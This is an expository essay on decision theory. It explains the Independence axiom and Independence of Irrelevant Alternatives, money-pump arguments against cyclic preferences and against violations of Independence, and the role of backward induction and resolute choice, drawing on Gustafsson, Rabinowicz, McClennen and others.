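# Money-pump arguments for the independence axioms and the role of backward induction

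## The two axioms and decisions taken in sequence

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. On this account, a rational agent's preferences fit a scale of utilities, numbers that measure how much she values each possible outcome, and she prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, one of which, Independence, has been disputed since the 1950s. Roughly, an agent who prefers one option to another should not reverse that preference when both options come with the same added chance of some third outcome. A separate condition, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA), requires that an agent who would pick an option from a menu still be willing to pick it when some of the other options are removed.

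Decision theorists often defend both axioms with money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which her preferences lead her to pay for what she could have kept for free. The philosopher Edward McClennen objected in 2009 that these pumps work only if the agent reasons by backward induction, from her last choice to her first, and that such reasoning is unconvincing when she faces a sequence of offers. Whether he was right depends on what the two axioms are and how we model a decision made in several steps.

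### Preferences and prospects

A preference compares two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement about which option is more desirable, and this judgement explains the agent's choices. On a rival view popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. The basic relation is weak preference, which an agent has when she likes A at least as much as B. If she also likes B at least as much as A, she is indifferent. If she does not, she prefers A to B. If she likes neither option at least as much as the other, she has a preferential gap, as someone might between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

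Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, an agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity is the axiom that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.

The options here are prospects. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A sure thing is a prospect with one possible outcome. "ApC" stands for the prospect of A with probability p and otherwise C. Since A may itself be a lottery, ApC can have several stages. If A is an even chance of $10 and p is 0.4, then ApC contains a 0.2 chance of $10 from A. Decision theorists normally assume that only these overall chances count, so that a two-stage lottery is the same prospect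 as a one-stage lottery with the same final odds. This assumption matters once the agent can make a choice after one stage and before the next.

The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of the probability of o times the utility of o:

EU(X) = Σ Pr(o) · u(o)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences fit this formula, and Independence is one of the axioms in the modern statement of their result.

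### Independence in three strengths

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Each preference seems reasonable on its own. Let A be the sure million, B the even chance of $3 million, C nothing, and p two thirds. Then the two-in-three chance of $1 million is ApC and the one-in-three chance of $3 million is BpC. She therefore prefers A to B but BpC to ApC, even though ApC and BpC are just A and B, each mixed with the same one-third chance of C.

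Authors state the axiom that she breaks in different strengths. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, separates three versions, each of which covers all prospects A, B and C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1:

- Weak strict-preference version: if she prefers A to B, then she does not prefer BpC to ApC.
- Strong strict-preference version: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers ApC to BpC.
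- Biconditional weak-preference version: she likes A at least as much as B if and only if she likes ApC at least as much as BpC.

An agent violates the weak version only if she reverses her preference, as the agent above does. She also violates the strong version if she prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC, or has a gap between them. She violates the biconditional version in further cases, where she starts without a strict preference. For example, she may be indifferent between A and B but prefer ApC to BpC. The remaining cases all involve gaps, so for an agent with complete preferences, each stronger version adds exactly one new kind of violation.

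The standard axiomatization of expected utility theory, which Gustafsson takes from a 1967 proof by Jensen, consists of Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the strong strict-preference version of Independence. Together, these four axioms are necessary and sufficient for expected utility. An agent satisfies Continuity if, whenever she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. The weak version of Independence cannot replace the strong one, so an argument that rules out only outright reversals of preference does not establish expected utility theory, even if the argument is sound.

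It is easy to check that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all three versions. The expected utility of ApC is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C), and likewise for B, so

EU(ApC) − EU(BpC) = p · [EU(A) − EU(B)]

The term for C cancels, and because p is positive, the difference on the left has the same sign as the difference between A and B alone. This is also the intuition behind the axiom, since she gets C with probability 1 − p whichever option she takes, so C seems to give her no reason to favour one over the other.

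### The Allais gambles

The best-known reason to doubt Independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953 with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. The modern version has four gambles in dollars:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
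| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees them a million, and a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too high for a chance at five million. In the other pair they will probably get nothing whichever they choose, so a slightly larger risk seems worth taking for the larger prize.

No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then subtracting the common 0.89·u($1M) from both sides leaves

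0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0)

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves the same two quantities with the inequality reversed. The gambles in each pair differ only in the first two columns, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4.

Let A be $1 million for sure, B a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, C $1 million for sure, D nothing, and p 0.11. Gambles 1 to 4 are then ApC, BpC, ApD and BpD, and an agent with the Allais preferences prefers ApC to BpC and BpD to ApD. As Gustafsson notes, these preferences by themselves violate the biconditional version of Independence but neither of the strict-preference versions, because they don't include a comparison of A with B. If she prefers A to B, her choice of Gamble 4 violates a strict-preference version. If she prefers B to A, her choice of Gamble 1 does.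 She can satisfy both strict-preference versions only if she has no preference between A and B. Gustafsson therefore also states a condition that the Allais preferences violate directly, Independence for Constant Prospects, which says that if she prefers ApC to BpC, then she does not prefer BpD to ApD.

Defenders of these preferences mostly argue that an outcome's value, or its contribution to the value of a gamble, depends on what else might have happened. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may bring a regret that winning nothing in a long shot does not. If the regret counts as part of the outcome, the $0 in Gamble 2 is a different, worse outcome than the other zeros, and the conflict with Independence disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that one could rescue any violation of any axiom this way. Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes as they are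 and changes the theory. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, how much a bad outcome counts against a gamble depends partly on the other possible outcomes, and she gives up the part of the standard axioms that corresponds to Independence.

Examples alone therefore do not settle whether rationality requires Independence. People who find the Allais preferences sensible are unlikely to accept the axiom just because it looks plausible in the abstract, so its defenders turn to what happens to an agent with those preferences over a series of choices.

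### Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives

IIA, in the sense that matters for money pumps, is a condition on one person's choices. The set c(T) contains the option or options that an agent is willing to choose from a menu T. She satisfies IIA if, for every smaller menu S within T, any option in c(T) that is still available in S is also in c(S). Economists call this Amartya Sen's property alpha, or contraction consistency. Axiom 7 in R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) expresses the same condition in terms of larger menus, saying that adding new acts to a decision problem cannot make an act optimal if it was not optimal before. *Rationality*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, lists a condition of this name as a further axiom that one can add to completeness and transitivity.

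A stock example of a violation is the polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, he takes the small one. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium one. He chooses the medium slice from the larger menu and turns it down in the smaller one. (Here too one can redescribe the options. "The largest slice on the plate" may be what he is avoiding, and the medium slice fits that description in only one of the menus.)

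Anyone who chooses by a fixed preference relation, and takes an option whenever she prefers nothing else on the menu to it, satisfies IIA (Sen's property alpha), because if she prefers nothing in T to x, she prefers nothing in any subset of T to x. The converse also requires Sen's property gamma, which says that if she would choose an option from each of two menus, she would also choose it from the two combined. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) restates the result that alpha and gamma together are equivalent to choosing by a single relation between pairs of options.

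IIA and Independence are easy to confuse because in both, something "irrelevant" is supposed to make no difference. In IIA it is another option the agent could take, while in Independence it is another outcome she might get, with the same probability, whichever option she takes. The polite guest violates IIA in a choice that involves no lottery. Someone with Allais preferences violates Independence, but she can still satisfy IIA by ranking all prospects from best to worst and always taking the best one available.

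Two more conditions share the name. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, if two parties would settle on a certain agreement, they must still settle on it when some of the other possible agreements become unavailable and their fallback stays the same. In Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, how society ranks x against y may depend only on how the individual voters rank x against y. Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after polling, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* remarks that the example seems not to illustrate it. We naturally imagine that the voters' preferences stay the same while the set of candidates shrinks, which is much closer to Sen's condition than to Arrow's.

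### Decision trees and backward induction

A decision tree is a diagram, read from left to right, of a decision that takes several steps. At a choice node, drawn as a square, the agent chooses which branch to follow. At a chance node, drawn as a circle, a chance event determines the branch, and each branch has a probability. The tips show the final outcomes for the agent.

In a small decision tree with two choice nodes and no chance nodes, an agent who cares only about money starts with a voucher worth $50. At node 1, a dealer offers to swap it for one worth $45. If she refuses, he makes no further offer. If she accepts, then at node 2 he offers to swap the $45 voucher for one worth $60. She knows all this beforehand.

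To use backward induction, she starts with node 2, where she predicts she would choose $60 over $45. She then goes back to node 1. Accepting the first swap would lead to $60 and refusing it would leave her with $50, so she accepts. In a longer tree, she would keep replacing each last choice with its predicted result until she reached the start.

When she decides what to choose at node 2, she considers only what she can still get from there, not what she gave up on the way. This relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on the part of the tree she can still reach from it.

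Chance nodes add one operation, averaging. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, give the example of someone planning a walk in the Lake District. With a waterproof, the walk is worth 10 units of utility if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without one, it is worth 5 in rain and 20 in the dry. The chance of rain is one half, so both options have an expected utility of 12.5. But she can first buy a newspaper with a forecast. With probability 0.6 it predicts rain, and the chance of rain is then 0.7. Otherwise it predicts dry weather, and the chance of rain is 0.2. Working backwards, she would take the waterproof after a forecast of rain (11.5 against 9.5) and leave it at home after a dry forecast (17 against 14). Buying the newspaper is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, less its price, so she should buy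 it if it costs less than 1.2.

She could also have listed all six complete plans at the outset, such as "buy the paper, take the waterproof if it predicts rain, leave it otherwise", and picked the best. This gives the same answer for someone who maximises expected utility, so long as every event in the tree has some chance of happening. The two methods can disagree for other agents, and Huntley and Troffaes mention that one might count such a disagreement as a philosophical flaw in the agent's way of deciding.

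Suppose the agent who preferred the sure million first faces a chance node. With probability two thirds she will get to choose between A ($1 million for sure) and B (an even chance of $3 million), and otherwise she gets nothing. At the start, the plan to take B is the prospect BpC and the plan to take A is ApC, and she prefers BpC. If she reaches the choice, she no longer faces the one-third chance of nothing. She is choosing between A and B themselves, and she prefers A. Her preferences stay the same throughout, but if she acts on them, she will not carry out the plan she likes best at the start.

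To show how an exploiter could profit from this by charging her, I use the notion of a souring. A souring of a prospect is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, usually the same prospect minus a small fee. I write A⁻ for a souring of A. When the prospect is a lottery, she pays the fee whatever the outcome, so a souring of BpC is B⁻pC⁻.

Money-pump arguments also need the assumption that whenever she prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that she still prefers to Y. The idea is that she must prefer X by some margin, so there must be some fee small enough for her to pay. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything.

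### Four ways of choosing in a tree

How an agent fares in a tree depends on her preferences and also on how she connects one choice with the next. The literature distinguishes four ways:

- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last she will ever make.
- A naive agent acts on the plan that now looks best, without asking whether she will keep to it.
- A sophisticated agent predicts by backward induction what she will choose later, and chooses now in the light of that.
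- A resolute agent keeps to the plan she adopted, even at a later node where, without the plan, she would choose otherwise.

In the voucher example, a myopic agent refuses to swap $50 for $45, so she never gets the better offer. With any of the other three ways of choosing, she ends up with $60, because her later choice fits her plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces sequential choice with the story of Ulysses, in which naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers act differently. Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for good. He can have his men tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home to Ithaca, or he can sail unbound and decide when he hears the song. Before he sails, he would most prefer to go unbound and carry on home. A naive Ulysses sets out on that plan and ends up on the island. A sophisticated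 Ulysses foresees this and asks to be tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song and keeps going because that was his plan.

The song changes what Ulysses wants, whereas the agents in money-pump arguments keep the same preferences throughout. Their temptation to abandon a plan comes from the structure of the tree, as it did for the agent who planned on B and then preferred A. If she is sophisticated, she assumes that she would choose A and reasons backward from there. If she is resolute, she chooses B because she planned to. She thereby gives up decision-tree separability, since her reason for choosing B lies in a part of the tree that she has already left.

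## The money pump against cyclic preferences, and what foresight does to it

The best-known money pump targets cyclic preferences rather than violations of Independence or IIA. An agent has cyclic preferences if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences violate Transitivity. The pump involves no lotteries, and backward induction keeps the agent from losing money in one version but leads her to lose money in another.

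*Money-Pump Arguments* retells the original story, from a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, about someone with a job offer from a university. The dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case she gives up only $500 for a more prestigious post. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in prestige.

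Cyclic preferences can arise naturally. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz gives several examples in which someone compares options in pairs and in more than one respect. Suppose she prefers whichever of two options is better in most respects. With a hundred options and a hundred respects, each option after the first may beat the one before it in ninety-nine respects, while option 1 beats option 100 in ninety-nine.

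It is less clear what she should do if the dean lets her pick from all three contracts at once, since for each contract there is another that she prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if she cannot rationally choose anything from the whole set, and benign if she can. An agent with a benign cycle violates IIA. If she would take A from all three, for example, IIA requires her to be willing to take A when the choice is between A and C, but there she takes only C. The same problem arises if she would take B or C. In the pumps below, the dean only offers to swap one contract for another, so the kind of cycle makes no difference.

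### Three offers

She starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for a fee of $20. If she accepts, he offers to swap C for B for another $20, and if she accepts that too, he offers to swap B for A for another $20. The offers stop as soon as she refuses one. What she ends up with depends on how many swaps she accepts:

| Swaps accepted | Final contract | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (full professor) | $0 |
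| 1 | C (assistant professor) | $20 |
| 2 | B (associate professor) | $40 |
| 3 | A (full professor) | $60 |

The fees are small enough that she prefers each row to the one above it. She also prefers the first row to the last, which is the same contract minus $60 (A⁻ in the notation for sourings).

A myopic agent accepts all three offers, because each swap on its own gets her a contract she prefers at a price she is willing to pay. She ends up with the contract she started with and is $60 poorer.

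A naive agent may also end up with A⁻. She has to pick a plan, but whichever outcome she aims for, she prefers another. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore considers a more lenient rule for choosing from a cycle. She may not choose X if she prefers some Y both to X and to everything she likes less than X. The rule excludes A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only outcome she likes less than A⁻. It allows her to aim for A, B or C. If she aims for B, she accepts the first two offers. The third is a choice between A⁻ and B, and she prefers A⁻, so she pays. If she aims for A, she refuses the first offer and loses nothing. The standard pump is therefore certain to work only on a myopic agent.

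### Seeing what is coming

A myopic agent loses money even if she knows all about the later offers, because she doesn't use what she knows. An agent who hasn't heard about them can also lose money, but there needn't be anything wrong with her preferences or reasoning. The same is true of someone who sells an old painting cheaply to a dealer who recognises the artist. So the pump counts against cyclic preferences only if the agent knows at least as much as the exploiter, including what he plans to offer her and when. *Money-Pump Arguments* also mentions Briggs's slightly different condition, which depends less on what the exploiter knows than on whether he behaves as the agent expects.

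But Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that an agent with cyclic preferences who knows about all the offers can act on that knowledge: "He need not act as if he wore blinders." If she sees where the offers are leading, she may well turn one down, and that stops the pump.

Schick's reply does not tell us which offer she will refuse. Backward induction does:

1. At the third offer, she would choose A less $60 over B less $40, so she would accept.
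2. At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A less $60, while refusing would leave her with C less $20. Since she prefers C to A even without the larger fee, we can assume that she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting would therefore lead to C less $20, and refusing would leave her with A. She accepts.

So she takes C and stops. She has paid $20, but for a contract she prefers to the one she had and could not have got for free.

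The second step assumes that she prefers C less $20 to A less $60. Rabinowicz also considers the opposite preference. In that case she would accept both the second and third offers, so accepting the first would mean paying $60 for the contract she already has. She therefore turns down the first offer and keeps A.

He also shows that the defence works for longer cycles and for any number of rounds. She correctly predicts what she will end up with if she accepts the first offer, so she accepts only if she prefers that to what she has. She will also never go all the way round the cycle. If she foresaw ending up with some contract after a full round or more, she could have stopped at that contract earlier and paid fewer fees.

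McClennen himself accepted this in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, where he argued that a sophisticated agent escapes the pump and only a short-sighted one falls for it. Rabinowicz took the same view in 1995. Backward induction protects the agent in this tree, so anyone who relies on the standard pump cannot also assume that the agent uses backward induction.

### Offers that come back

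In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works despite this defence. The only change is that if she refuses an offer, the dean makes the same offer again at the next stage, until he has made three offers in all. She knows this beforehand too. Her final contract and the total she pays still depend only on how many swaps she accepts, so the four outcomes are the same as before. But she can no longer end the series by refusing.

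The new tree has seven choice nodes. The table works through them from the last stage to the first, assuming at each node that she will later choose as the rows above it predict:

| Offer | Swaps already accepted | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | A less $60 | B less $40 | Accept |
| Third | 1 | B less $40 | C less $20 | Accept |
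| Third | 0 | C less $20 | A | Accept |
| Second | 1 | A less $60 | B less $40 | Accept |
| Second | 0 | B less $40 | C less $20 | Accept |
| First | 0 | A less $60 | B less $40 | Accept |

(The second row covers two nodes, since the swap she has already accepted may have come at the first offer or at the second.)

If she holds C at the second offer, she could refuse in the standard pump and keep C. Here, the dean would come back with B, and she would accept and end up with B less $40. Accepting the second offer leads instead to A less $60, which she prefers. She faces the same comparison at the first offer, because if she refused it she would accept the remaining two. She therefore accepts every time and pays $60 for the contract she started with, even though she knew from the start that she would.

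Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of offers. Suppose m offers will follow the present one, and the agent predicts that she will accept them all. If she accepts now, she will make m + 1 more swaps, and if she refuses, she will make m. The extra swap takes her one contract further round the cycle, to one that she prefers even after the extra fee. So she accepts, whatever m is. However, the dean must stop after a multiple of three swaps. After four, she would hold C less $80, and if she still prefers that to A, she has not paid for something she could have kept for free.

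As Rabinowicz points out, the pump works because the exploiter keeps making offers after a refusal. If a refusal ended the offers, the agent would be back in the first tree, where she stops at C. The backward-induction solution also assumes that she would still choose rationally after refusing the first offer, even though backward induction counts that refusal as a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this contentious assumption by using a pump in which she pays at the first offer.

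Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, tries both pumps on an imaginary agent, George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel considers reasonable. As Rabinowicz explains it, George compares two options on the supposition that he will get one or the other, and this supposition can change what he expects each option to lead to. Because the supposition differs for each pair, his preferences can form a cycle even though he ranks the options consistently on any one supposition.

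Backward induction protects George from the first pump but makes him vulnerable to the second. He would be safe from both if he were capable of resolute choice. Sobel thinks George's lack of this capacity is a misfortune rather than his fault. Sobel therefore accepts that an exploiter could take George's money, but denies that this makes George's preferences unreasonable.

Whether a pump presupposes backward induction thus depends on the tree. A myopic agent pays in both of these trees, while a sophisticated agent pays only in the second. An argument against cyclic preferences that uses the first tree doesn't need to assume backward induction, but it relies on an agent who fails to use what she knows. The second tree works even if she uses everything she knows, but the argument then has to assume backward induction. McClennen's 2009 objection could apply to the second kind of argument without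 applying to the first, so we have to check it against the particular trees that people use to defend Independence and IIA.

### What else the argument needs

A way of choosing determines only what the agent chooses, given her preferences. A money-pump argument needs several further assumptions to conclude that those preferences are irrational.

One assumption is that she will pay some small fee to get what she prefers. This may not hold if she cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, because even the smallest coin may be too much to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that the exploiter could instead ask her to accept a small chance of losing a coin. He would then profit only some of the time, but he would still risk nothing.

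Her preferences must also stay the same throughout the series. Hansson and Nozick, among others, have objected that agents should be free to revise their preferences. If she stopped preferring C to A before the first offer, for example, the dean would get nothing from her. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

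The series of offers has to be possible as well, and for some cyclic preferences it may not be. John Broome gives the example of someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. If the choice is between home and mountaineering, she chooses mountaineering, since staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences need not form a cycle, because she can distinguish "home when the only alternative is Rome" from "home when the only alternative is mountaineering". If she also prefers mountaineering to "home when the only alternative is Rome", her preferences are cyclic. But nobody could offer her a choice between those two options, because offering mountaineering would make it an alternative to staying at home.

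Gustafsson answers that she may rationally care about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives as such. An exploiter could therefore offer her a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. Gustafsson relies on the principle that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Without a restriction like this, the agent in the dean's office could also escape the money pump by claiming to prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". The argument is therefore less purely formal than it looks, because it requires prior views about which differences a rational agent may care about.

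The two remaining assumptions are needed to infer irrationality from a loss. According to the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by refusing all the exploiter's offers. In 2002 the philosopher Isaac Levi denied that accepting the persistent dean's offers is irrational. Rabinowicz sets out his objection in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. At the first offer, the agent cannot decide to refuse all three. She can only refuse the first and predict what she will do about the others. So she never chooses an option when a better one is open to her, and Levi regards the fees as merely a tax on having cyclic preferences.

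*Money-Pump Arguments* replies to this kind of objection that her first choice is sensible, given her preferences, and that the argument is directed at the preferences themselves. The only thing that stops her from refusing every offer is that she will prefer to swap when the time comes. That seems to be why she loses money, but Sobel could accept the same explanation of George's losses and still regard them as a misfortune.

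Rabinowicz draws a more limited conclusion than Gustafsson. He argues that an agent who wants to be able to decide on each offer as it comes should not have cyclic preferences, but that this does not make such preferences irrational in themselves. He compares the agent to a couple who own things in common. Of three items x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while the husband prefers z to y. Neither has cyclic preferences, but a trader can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has chosen irrationally.

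Gustafsson's response to a similar comparison, with two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, also applies here. The husband and wife want different things, and the trader exploits their disagreement. The agent in the dean's office has the same preferences at every offer, so her loss comes from the cycle in those preferences rather than from a conflict between what she wants at different times.

The argument needs the remaining assumption to show that cyclic preferences are irrational even for people who will never suffer the loss. Gustafsson calls it the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have those preferences in every situation.

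Dutch book arguments, which use bets that guarantee a loss to show that one's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, rely on the same step. As Christensen (1996) notes, many people regard the step as a non sequitur, because no clever bookies know our degrees of belief and can compel us to bet with them. Likewise, someone with cyclic preferences is unlikely ever to meet the dean. If the reason to avoid cyclic preferences were to protect one's savings, this objection would be hard to answer.

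Gustafsson replies that there is no such thing as rational luck. Suppose two people have the same cyclic preferences, and only one of them ever meets an exploiter. It would be odd if that made her less rational than the other, since she was only less lucky. On this view, the pump tests whether the preferences are defective, so the size of the fee and the chance of having to pay it don't matter. The reply is persuasive, but it shows only that the two people are equally rational or equally irrational. To show that they are both irrational, one still has to convince Levi and Sobel that the person who pays the dean is irrational.

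## The money pump against violations of Independence

Gustafsson's pump for Independence works on an agent who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Her preferences contain no cycle, so the dean's offers would not work on her. But if she must choose between the sure million and the even chance after a preliminary lottery, she will abandon the plan she liked best at the start. An exploiter can charge her for a way to avoid that choice.

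### Paying to avoid an offer

Let A again be $1 million for sure, B an even chance of $3 million, C nothing, and p = 2/3. She prefers A to B, but BpC to ApC.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, she starts out holding BpC. We can think of it as a ticket that pays out in two stages. With probability two thirds an event E occurs, and she gets to toss a coin for $3 million. Otherwise she gets nothing. She knows in advance that an exploiter will make her up to two offers:

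- A buy-out: before anyone knows whether E occurs, she can pay him $100 to make no more offers. She keeps the ticket.
- A swap: if she refuses the buy-out and E occurs, he offers her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

The $100 stands for any fee small enough that she would rather have the ticket minus the fee than ApC. She has three plans, and each column of the table has a probability of one third:

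| Plan | E occurs, heads | E occurs, tails | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers (BpC) | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse the buy-out, accept the swap (ApC) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay for the buy-out (B⁻pC⁻) | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 |

If she uses backward induction, she first considers the swap, where she would choose between A and B. She prefers A, so she would accept the swap. Refusing the buy-out would therefore give her ApC. Paying for it would give her B⁻pC⁻, which she prefers, so she pays.

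In every column, she ends up $100 worse off than if she had refused both offers. The exploiter never has to make the swap that she pays to avoid. (She has reason to believe that he would make it, since an even chance of $3 million is worth more than $1 million to anyone who can afford the risk.)

We can compare the plans column by column only because the same event E decides what the ticket is worth whether or not she pays. If paying gave her a new ticket with the same odds, the new ticket would sometimes win when the old one would have lost. She would still have paid $100 for odds she already had, but she would not be certain to end up worse off.

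An expected utility maximiser never pays for the buy-out. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers ApC to BpC, so she refuses the buy-out and accepts the swap later. If she prefers B to A, she refuses both offers.

Gustafsson credits earlier versions of this tree to Peter Hammond (1988) and to Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010). He had also sketched it in a footnote to his 2020 paper.

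### Agents who do not look ahead

A myopic agent with the same preferences compares the ticket with the ticket minus $100 and refuses the buy-out, so she pays nothing. If E occurs, she compares $1 million with the coin toss and accepts the swap.

A naive agent also pays nothing. Of the three plans, she most prefers to refuse both offers, so she refuses the buy-out. If E occurs, she can still either take A or keep B. She now prefers A, so she accepts the swap.

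Both agents end up with ApC although they started with a prospect they preferred, but they have not paid for something they could have kept for free. Compared with keeping the ticket, they lose $2 million if the coin would have landed heads and gain $1 million if tails. A resolute agent does better by her own preferences, since she refuses both offers as planned and keeps BpC without paying.

So this tree exploits only an agent who uses backward induction, whereas backward induction keeps the agent from losing money in the standard pump against cyclic preferences.

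Philosophers often call the naive agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she starts on a plan she will not carry out. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, considers whether this gives her a practical reason to satisfy Independence, since abandoning plans often leaves people worse off. He points out that she can avoid the inconsistency by foreseeing what she will do and planning accordingly. His *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) adds that she can also avoid it by adjusting her later preferences to the plan. In Gustafsson's pump, the sophisticated agent uses the first remedy and carries out her plan exactly, but the plan is to give the exploiter $100.

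### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson needs six assumptions to conclude from the tree that her preferences are irrational. Four are familiar from the pump against cyclic preferences: she would pay some small fee to get what she prefers, the series of offers is possible, and the Principles of Unexploitability and Preferential Invulnerability hold. The fifth is decision-tree separability, so that she decides on the swap by comparing A with B alone. The sixth is backward induction, but he needs only the restricted form, which assumes that she chooses rationally at nodes she can reach without an earlier irrational choice.

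He does not need Completeness, Transitivity or any principle about which lotteries are better than others. Someone who accepts the backward-induction version of the pump against cyclic preferences therefore has little basis for rejecting this one.

The agent is still easier to defend here than in the dean's office, where she pays to return to where she started. Here she pays to keep herself from making a choice that she would now regret, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Levi called the fees in the dean's office a tax on cyclic preferences, and the $100 looks even more like payment for a useful service. Gustafsson's reply to Levi, that the agent needs the service only because of her own preferences, applies here too, but it will not persuade someone who thinks those preferences are worth the $100.

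One could also object that the table leaves out regret. If she refuses both offers and the coin lands tails, she gets nothing after turning down $1 million. She may find that worse than losing $100 on a ticket that never gave her the chance of a sure million. Refusing both offers would then no longer be better in every column. But if regret counts as part of the outcome, getting nothing after choosing B over A is a different outcome from getting nothing with the ticket. Her original preferences then do not violate Independence, just as counting regret removed the conflict in the Allais gambles, so the objection does not defend the agents the pump targets.

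### From the weak version to the stronger ones

The pump works only against an agent who reverses her preference, so it supports only the weak version of Independence. Gustafsson constructs a deliberately implausible rival to expected utility theory, Cancelling Utility Theory, to show that the weak version is not enough for expected utility theory.

The theory sorts final outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. Cancelling outcomes are not bad in themselves, but each chance of one wipes out an equal chance of a good outcome. If G(X) is the chance of a good outcome in X and K(X) the chance of a cancelling one, the value of X is

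V(X) = max{G(X) − K(X), 0}

An agent who prefers prospects with a higher V satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the weak version of Independence. If she mixes two prospects with the same third one in the same proportion, their G − K values shrink by the same factor and then change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The floor at zero can make the prospects' values equal but cannot reverse their order.

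However, she violates the strong version. She prefers a good outcome (value 1) to a neutral one (value 0). If she mixes each with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both mixtures have value 0, so she is indifferent between them.

The original pump does not work against an agent who holds the ticket and prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. She foresees that she would accept the swap, but she likes ApC just as much as the ticket. She therefore prefers ApC to the ticket minus $100 and refuses to pay.

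Gustafsson's solution is to make A slightly worse, which turns her indifference into a reversal:

1. She prefers $1 million to B by some margin, so we can suppose that she still prefers $999,000 to B.
2. She prefers a two-in-three chance of $1 million to a two-in-three chance of $999,000.
3. She likes BpC as much as the two-in-three chance of $1 million. By Transitivity, she therefore prefers BpC to the two-in-three chance of $999,000.

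She now prefers $999,000 (A⁻) to B, but BpC to A⁻pC. The exploiter can run the same pump by offering her $999,000 instead of $1 million in exchange for the coin toss and charging a small enough fee for the buy-out.

Step 2 uses a principle of stochastic dominance: a lottery gets worse if we sour one of its possible results and leave the rest unchanged. This principle is a special case of the strong version of Independence, in which the less preferred prospect is a souring of the other, so the argument assumes part of its conclusion.

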